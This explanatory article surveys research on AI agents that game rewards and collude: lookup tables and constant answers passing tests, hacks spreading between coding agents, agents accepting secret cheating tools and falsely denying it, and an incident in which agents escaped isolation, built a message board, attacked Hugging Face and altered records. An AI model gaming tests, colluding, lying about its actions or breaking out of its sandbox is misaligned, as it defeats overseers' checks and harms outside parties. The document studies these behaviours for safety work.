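| Constant answer | The same reply to every input earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program that agents had to write from scratch passed its work to an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solution | The finished code was still available in the project's history or online | 14 |
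| Lookup table | A program stored the outputs for the public test inputs | 2 |

These counts show where the researchers made repairs, not how often agents exploited each fault. A leaked answer, for example, needed repair even if no agent had used it yet.

When researchers closed one loophole, agents often found another. In an environment called OpenSWE, the researchers removed solutions from the project histories, but one audit found that agents then downloaded the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, and accounted for about 87% of the total reward in the audit. The researchers then limited which addresses agents could reach rather than block all access, because many tasks needed the internet.

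"Delegation" here means handing the work to existing software, not to a teammate. In one task, agents had to write a database server in Rust, but their Rust program only started a server written in Python. The safeguard against this had never worked. Zarov and colleagues now check the program's source code and how it is built, instead of relying on limits on what it can do while running.

An agent built the most successful lookup table by running a real C compiler on the public test programs and storing the outputs, then submitted the table as a compiler. The environment already tested submissions on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations changed only names and spacing, so the table matched all 518 copies. It scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time. Only using new programs for every test would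 prevent this cheating completely.

Constant answers paid off when most test cases had the same result. In a graphics task, 93% of the visible cases of one type expected a failure. A driver that always reported failure accounted for about 80% of each of the top three scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37. One repair is to score such tests with Youden's J:

J = (share of valid inputs accepted) + (share of invalid inputs rejected) − 1

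A program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 on average. Another environment had multiplied the two shares instead, which also gives a constant answer a score of 0 but gives a coin flip 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### Would a single agent find the same hacks?

None of the five kinds of reward hacking requires a team, because one agent that can run commands and read feedback could find them all. Single agents do hack their rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's o3 did so, and *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents that game their tool calls.

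A team may still find loopholes more often than a single agent. If each of nine agents independently has a 5% chance of finding a loophole, the chance that at least one does is about 37%. Avalon's agents share files and a score, so one discovery can raise the reward for the whole team, including members who never saw the loophole. But a teammate might notice the hack and object. Zarov and colleagues did not report separate hacking rates for teams and single agents, although their training included both.

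One fault found in the audit requires several agents. In 24 environments, agents working at the same time interfered with one another's use of shared files, counters or graders. Zarov and colleagues class this as a grading fault rather than a hack, but it could also give a team a score it didn't earn.

### Can one agent's hack spread to its teammates?

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether agents copy a hack from a teammate. To create agents that hack, they first trained four base models on about 47,000 artificial documents that described tricks for fooling a testing program and called those tricks misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, they trained the models for 500 steps with GRPO on hard programming problems, rewarding them for passing tests that the tricks could fool. All four models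 learned to hack, although their prompts didn't mention the tricks.

Two of these models became the sources. The one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed how the testing program reported failures, and the one based on Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the tests early. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter test that the tricks couldn't bypass. They inspected 400 of these submissions by hand and confirmed that all were hacks. This measure undercounts cheating because it leaves out other kinds of cheating and tricks added to correct solutions.

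The sources then worked with 14 other models in three ways. In the code test, the other model saw up to ten of the source's solutions to different problems, all labelled as having passed. In the shared-memory test, it worked on 12 problems alongside the source and could read both agents' earlier submissions and results. In the planning test, the source wrote a plan in words and the other model wrote the code. These are the percentages of hacks with the Qwen source:

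| Model | Code, ten examples | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt | Plan, revised after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 28.7 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
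| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 40.9 |

The last column counts a problem if any of up to 16 attempts was a hack, so its rates are not directly comparable with the others. With an ordinary planner, no model's rate exceeded 1%. Sources that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning also passed on almost no hacking. Their highest rate was 2.1%, in the code test.

The Gemma source's trick spread less, reaching at most 28% through code and about 6% through plans. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source's extra file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, while the Gemma source's command to quit looks unrelated to the problem.

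A model's resistance in one test didn't predict its resistance in another. Llama 3.3 70B copied nothing from the Qwen source's code but often carried out its plans, perhaps because it treated a plan as an instruction. GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt in the code test, but after it failed and received the test results, it hacked in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten.

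The set-up made copying easy. The problems were hard, and the prompts told the models that the testing program would automatically load any extra files they wrote. The rates therefore show that hacks can spread between agents, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The models that copied hacks weren't trained further during the experiment, so Hu and colleagues didn't test whether training would make a copied hack habitual. It could in a team like Avalon's, where a copied hack that raised the score would earn a positive advantage.

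### When does a hack become more common?

Hacks could persist after the agent that introduced them had left. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each agent saw only solutions that had passed from the agent before it. On hard problems, a trick introduced by a Gemma agent became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. The agents also added comments justifying the trick, and these comments became more frequent and persuasive. Qwen3-235B hacked in 87.1% of its submissions when it saw ten solutions from the sixth agent, compared with 15.6% when it saw ten from the original Gemma agent.

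A simple formula predicts whether a rare hack will spread. Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions are hacks, and each agent sees k of them. It sees a hack with probability of about kx and then copies it with probability θ. If it passes with probability u when it sees no hacks, the share of hacks among the next agent's passing solutions is about kxθ/u. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

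R = kθ/u

With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.25, R is 2 and the share doubles. If the agents pass 80% of the time, R is about 0.6 and the hack dies out. Hacks therefore spread most easily on problems that agents can rarely solve honestly.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimate of R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacks came with comments justifying them, and below 1 when they didn't. Hu and colleagues also mixed honest solutions into the candidates for the next agent. Under the formula, the hack should stop growing when honest solutions make up about 53% of the candidates, measured before the test removes failures. The hack spread when no honest solutions were added, persisted when they made up 36% of the candidates, and declined at 53% and 69%. These results support the formula, but they come from only one model, with three chains in each condition.

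### Who gets the work, and who checks it?

An orchestrator can also send more work to an agent that hacks, without hacking anything itself. Hu and colleagues had orchestrators choose among four coders, one of which hacked. The orchestrators could see each coder's earlier code and how often it had passed. Several chose the hacking coder more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model with the same label. They also did so without information about the coders' cost or size, so a good test record seems to have been enough.

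In another test, a model combined four coders' solutions into one. When only the hacking coder's solution had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack in 23.1% of cases if that coder was Qwen and 42.7% if it was Gemma. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5% of cases with Qwen and 12.8% with Gemma. Most other models had much lower rates. When at least one honest coder's solution had also passed, no model submitted a hack in more than 1% of cases.

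Asking coders to review whether their own solution was genuine reduced hacking for every model tested, at least when the Qwen source wrote the plans, but most still hacked sometimes. One weakness of self-review is that a model may excuse its own cheating. When Hu and colleagues questioned one of the hacking models, it correctly identified the tricks as cheating but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

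Separate reviewers blocked most hacks, and several let through none or almost none, though the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when told that a submission had passed its tests, so it may be better to withhold that information. An imperfect reviewer can still stop a hack from spreading, because it multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for hacks to its acceptance rate for other passing solutions. With R at 3.40, that ratio has to be below 1/3.40, or about 29%.

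## When do agents collude without being told to?

Agents collude when they coordinate for their own benefit against the interest of the people or parties they should be serving. Teamwork involves the same plans, messages and division of labour, so the difference is who gains and who loses. Two agents that review each other's code may be colluding if they approve a faulty program without checking it because approval is rewarded. If they approve it because both misread the specification, they share an error, as a proposer and solver do in co-cheating. A reward hack can also spread without coordination when agents copy it from each other.

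### An offer of a secret advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let competing agents choose whether to cheat together in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim they all match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a growing risk of elimination. The other game is a version of Cleanup in which each agent keeps its own apples and can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

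The offer had four steps:

1. One agent receives the offer of a secret tool and can refuse it without penalty.
2. If it accepts, it chooses a partner.
3. The partner receives an invitation and can also refuse.
4. The tool works only if both agree, and the other two players never learn about it.

One tool was a private message channel. The other was a secret hint that gave both partners the same advice, such as never to challenge each other. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

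Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness in its explanations but accepted anyway because the tool would help it win. An alliance also required the chosen partner to agree. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hint, it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

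### What made agents refuse?

Zeng and Rudzicz kept the tools the same and changed the description. The table shows how often four of the models accepted the channel and the hint, in per cent:

| Description of the offer | GPT-4.1 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair (standard) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Neutral: private and exclusive | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 58 / 90 | 100 / 49 |
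| Standard, without the word "unfair" | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 86 | 0 / 0 |
| Standard, not from the game's designer | 52 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| With ethical concerns | 0 / 0 | 62 / 55 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| With ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0 / 0 | 33 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Raising ethical concerns cut the larger models' acceptance to between 0% and 16%, but worked much less well on three of the four small ones. Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival also reduced acceptance in some cases. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but its acceptance of the channel stayed at 100%.

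The two models that had always refused accepted the same tools under the neutral description. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a refusal can depend on the wording rather than on what the tool does, and they point out that a real attacker would have no reason to call a tool unfair. This is a sound warning about tests, but accepting the neutral offer may not show a willingness to collude, because an agent in a game of bluffing could reasonably assume that a private channel is part of the game. The researchers therefore offered ordinary analysis and guidance tools in the same neutral words. Qwen and Claude accepted these at most 37% of the time, so they were not accepting everything, though they may have found the secret tools more useful.

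### What the alliances did

Zeng and Rudzicz tested how agents used the tools with only four small models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Liar's Bar, allies challenged 97.6% of claims without the private channel and 30.7% with it, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. They revealed their cards in about 80% of their messages and agreed not to challenge each other in 74%.

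The researchers measured the effect on the whole group with an equality score:

E = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |Wᵢ − Wⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Wᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is player i's total score, n is the number of players, and the first sum counts each pair twice. If four players score 30, 30, 10 and 10, the differences add up to 160, and E = 1 − 160/(8 × 80) = 0.75. Equal scores give E = 1. The channel lowered equality from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup, and the hint lowered it less in both games.

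The channel results are better evidence of uninstructed collusion because those agents worked out their pacts themselves, whereas agents with the hint were following advice to protect each other. Nobody trained the agents in these games, so the behaviour came from what the models had already learned.

### Newer models, and what they admit

Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the Liar's Bar offers with four more recent models. They also told some agents that an outside evaluator could see their decision. Each figure is the percentage of 50 offers that the model accepted, for the channel and the hint:

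| Model | Unfair offer | Unfair offer, evaluator can see | Neutral offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 68 | 0 / 36 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 / 28 | 0 / 2 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 |

These models refused unfair offers more often than most of the earlier ones did, but most still accepted 100% of offers that were described neutrally. Claude Sonnet 5 refused neutrally described offers when the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that could not see the decision. Its refusals may therefore depend more on the mention of evaluation than on the risk of being caught.

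The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had accepted it. Of 456 answers, 72 were false denials, and in 65 of these cases the agent kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the observer could see only the agent's report and not the record of its decision. Sonnet 5 produced at least 48 of the 72. It usually denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials are not specific to collusion. The two OpenAI models made false denials only about secret tools, and Opus 5 never denied accepting a tool.

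### How accurate feedback wears down a rule

Agents can also drift into breaking a rule together when nobody offers them a way to cheat. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PROVE*, using a game that Shi and colleagues had designed. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, exchanges messages with its partner, and then accepts or rejects the partner's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the partner's complete work log. But the messages can carry only about 1,000 characters, and the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000, so agents must always reject to follow the rule.

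The team earns 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was right, and both agents receive the same total. The partner's work is right 87% of the time, so accepting it without the log earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. The prompt tells the agents to maximise their reward while obeying the rule, but an agent that obeys is repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong.

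After each episode, the agents write a private note that they can read later, and the drift appears in these notes first. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting such work accepted it in the next episode 64% of the time after writing a note that relaxed the rule, and 11% of the time after other notes. Across ten models, pairs accepted each other's unverified work at least once in 93.6% of games, but never in the first episode.

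A penalty for accepting faulty work is an obvious remedy, but it has to be large. Suppose a verdict earns +1 if it matches the truth and −1 if it doesn't, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Rejecting without the log is the better choice only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.87, λ has to exceed about 11, and at p = 0.95 it has to exceed 36. Agents have more incentive to skip the check as they get better at their tasks.

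### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE stands for Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence. It leaves the game's points and feedback unchanged and trains the agents on a separate reward, which depends on whether the log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

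Without the log, rejecting is now always better, however reliable the partner is. But a correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it, so the agents have a reason to pass the log on when they can. A program compares the text of the messages with the text of the log to decide whether the log arrived.

Other outputs get the reward of the outcome they affect. A message gets the average reward of the two verdicts, and a private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Work on the agent's own task gets +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

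As in GRPO, the advantage compares attempts at the same tasks, but it does so at each step. Accepting without the log therefore gets a negative advantage when other attempts reject at that step, even if the rest of the game went well. A single score for the whole game could have reinforced the acceptance.

Luo and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes. Half of the purpose was to teach agents to keep accepting good work, so some games allowed messages long enough to carry the log. The results come from ten sequences of tasks that the model had not trained on, each with ten episodes:

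| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accept, log cannot be sent | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accept, log cannot be sent | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Acceptance once the complete log has arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Faulty work rejected, all games | 25.0% | 70.4% |
| Agents' own tasks solved, all games | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The 1.0% is a single episode out of 100. After training, the agents got more feedback that their rejections were wrong, because they rejected more. But they wrote a note relaxing the rule after such feedback in 32% of cases, down from 78% before training, and they acted on such a note 9% of the time, down from 72%.

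In a comparison after four updates, leaving out the reward for the agents' own tasks raised collusion from 8.3% to 25.0% and lowered task success from 86.7% to 80.8%. When the researchers reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit, the trained model still colluded in at most 1.7% of episodes, compared with 40% to 52% for the untrained model.

The method worked less well where the log could be sent. Even under a lenient check that ignores differences in punctuation, the trained agents accepted work without the complete log in 21% of verdicts, down from 35%. The evidence comes from one game and one training run. The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, which excludes many reviews that depend on judgment. Because training directly rewarded following the rule, the improvement is not emergent. The rule-breaking was emergent in the looser sense, although it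 grew within a game and not through changes to the weights.

### A bargain or two separate habits?

Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the log. This definition is broader than the usual one because it doesn't require the agents to have an agreement. Each agent gains by accepting, no matter what its partner does.

One of their tests suggests that the agents mostly learn separately to accept unverified work. An untrained agent did so in 69.0% of its verdicts when paired with a trained agent, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. If it had been trading favours, it should have stopped when its trained partner kept rejecting its work. The habit still harms whoever relies on the reviews. When the log could not be sent, 10.5% of the untrained agents' verdicts accepted faulty work, compared with 0.5% after training.

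In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) examined what keeps agents colluding once they have started. Using three other models, he let pairs of agents play until both had accepted unverified work twice, then saved the game and continued it under different conditions. After a notice that the rewards had stopped, the agents still accepted each other's work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Erasing both agents' memories reduced the rate to zero for all three models.

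When one agent was replaced and the rewards stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the agent that stayed still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, respectively. Gemini's rate was down from 100% with its old partner, so a partner's behaviour or arguments can matter. When the rewards continued, the pair often returned to accepting each other's work. Some DeepSeek and Gemini pairs had also agreed openly in their messages to relax the rule, which is closer to a bargain.

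Fixing the communication limit reduced collusion the most. Once complete logs could get through, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. A ten-point penalty for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect, and a message naming the violation clearly worked on only one of the three models. The agents could not both follow the rule and earn points, so it makes sense that removing this conflict worked better than punishing them.

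### Agents that should have worked alone

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and meant to isolate it from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents got past this isolation, set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within six days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

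About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. So they differed mainly in their tasks, what they had found out, and how much of their computing budget remained.

Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. The agent that started it had concluded that nobody could solve its task in the intended way, and it asked for ideas in its first message. OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

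Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had found their answers, and much of their later cooperation was an attempt to fool this nonexistent check. Most agents joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

This fits the definition of collusion much better than the review game does. The agents coordinated to get passing scores they had not earned, against OpenAI's interest and at the expense of an outside company. Their instructions required them to use the intended flaw, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task.

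### How they cooperated

Delegation began when the agent that had started the board was running low on budget and passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that took them on often passed parts to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

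The agents also built things for common use. They shared more than 5,000 files, kept automatic records of when their environments restarted, and set up personal mailboxes. At least two agents seem to have invented mailboxes independently. The first inventor's mailbox received no messages, but another agent copied the second inventor's idea, and the practice spread.

The agents developed rules for avoiding conflicts. They named owners for shared resources and used messages to hold, stop or veto an action. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent invited vetoes on a riskier plan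 but allowed only about 40 seconds for them.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to take part in dangerous experiments. Several of these agents crashed or ended their runs. Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism, and the agents often used that word in their reasoning. But many volunteers believed they could no longer succeed at their own tasks, so they gave up little by volunteering. The agent that first proposed one such experiment later decided not to run it on itself because the risk to its own score was too high.

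Any agent could have read the board without contributing, so the usual incentive to free-ride was strong, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign of free-riding. They had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons. An interest in the scorer appeared in 97 cases, an assignment from another agent in 25, and helping peers in 21. The researchers did not check the labels closely, but most agents seem to have expected some benefit for themselves.

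The agents' rules could also restrain them. One agent asked the board whether it could email a real person to request access to data. Another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first agent complied. But such objections rarely changed much, and more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main phase joined the attack. None alerted a human, which Avalon's agents had also largely stopped doing later in training.

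### What had training reinforced?

OpenAI trains its leading models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, which lets them start helpers, delegate tasks and exchange information. The research model's training had also aimed to improve persistence and teamwork. The agents had therefore been trained to delegate and share results, but OpenAI had not asked agents with separate tasks to do this with each other through a channel they had made themselves.

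That had also begun in training. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to supply it, and agents that found such notes added their own. OpenAI removed an early version of the message board in early July, when it rebuilt the affected system after an outage. Agents created a new one within two days of the tests restarting. OpenAI believes the habit arose because training with the official tool had taught the models that working with other agents is beneficial.

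In one of the training runs behind the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing on data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply, while the overall rate stayed about the same. This supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's conclusion that training reinforced such communication. Cheating on tasks increased more clearly, as did searching for weaknesses in the agents' surroundings when the expected tools were missing or broken. In some cases, agents earned reward for this behaviour.

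In the July tests, each agent had its own task and a score that did not depend on the others' success. The tests also measured the models without training them, so none of this is evidence about training on a shared reward. A shared reward may still have played a part earlier, because OpenAI does not explain how it divided reward between a main agent and its helpers when it trained them with the official tool. The incident shows that agents with separate scores can cooperate on a large scale when they face the same obstacle and can share what they learn.

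The cause remains uncertain because nobody ran the same tests with a model that lacked the collaboration training or without the impossible tasks. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the benchmark by a factor of more than 100. These experiments did not measure cooperation between agents.

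### How far can the review be trusted?

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but depended on it for evidence. They spent six days at its offices and worked with data it supplied, but could not query the research model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of what training reinforced comes from OpenAI's own analysis.

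The volume of material was another problem. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The same model had taken part in the incident. The researchers found no sign that it had misled them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

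Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% the agents had altered some of the record. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler alterations.

The anecdotes are therefore less certain than the overall scale, which the researchers could check by tracing a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Nearly all the transcripts also came from agents that had used the board, so they provide little evidence about the far larger number that never did, including any that found it but didn't use it.
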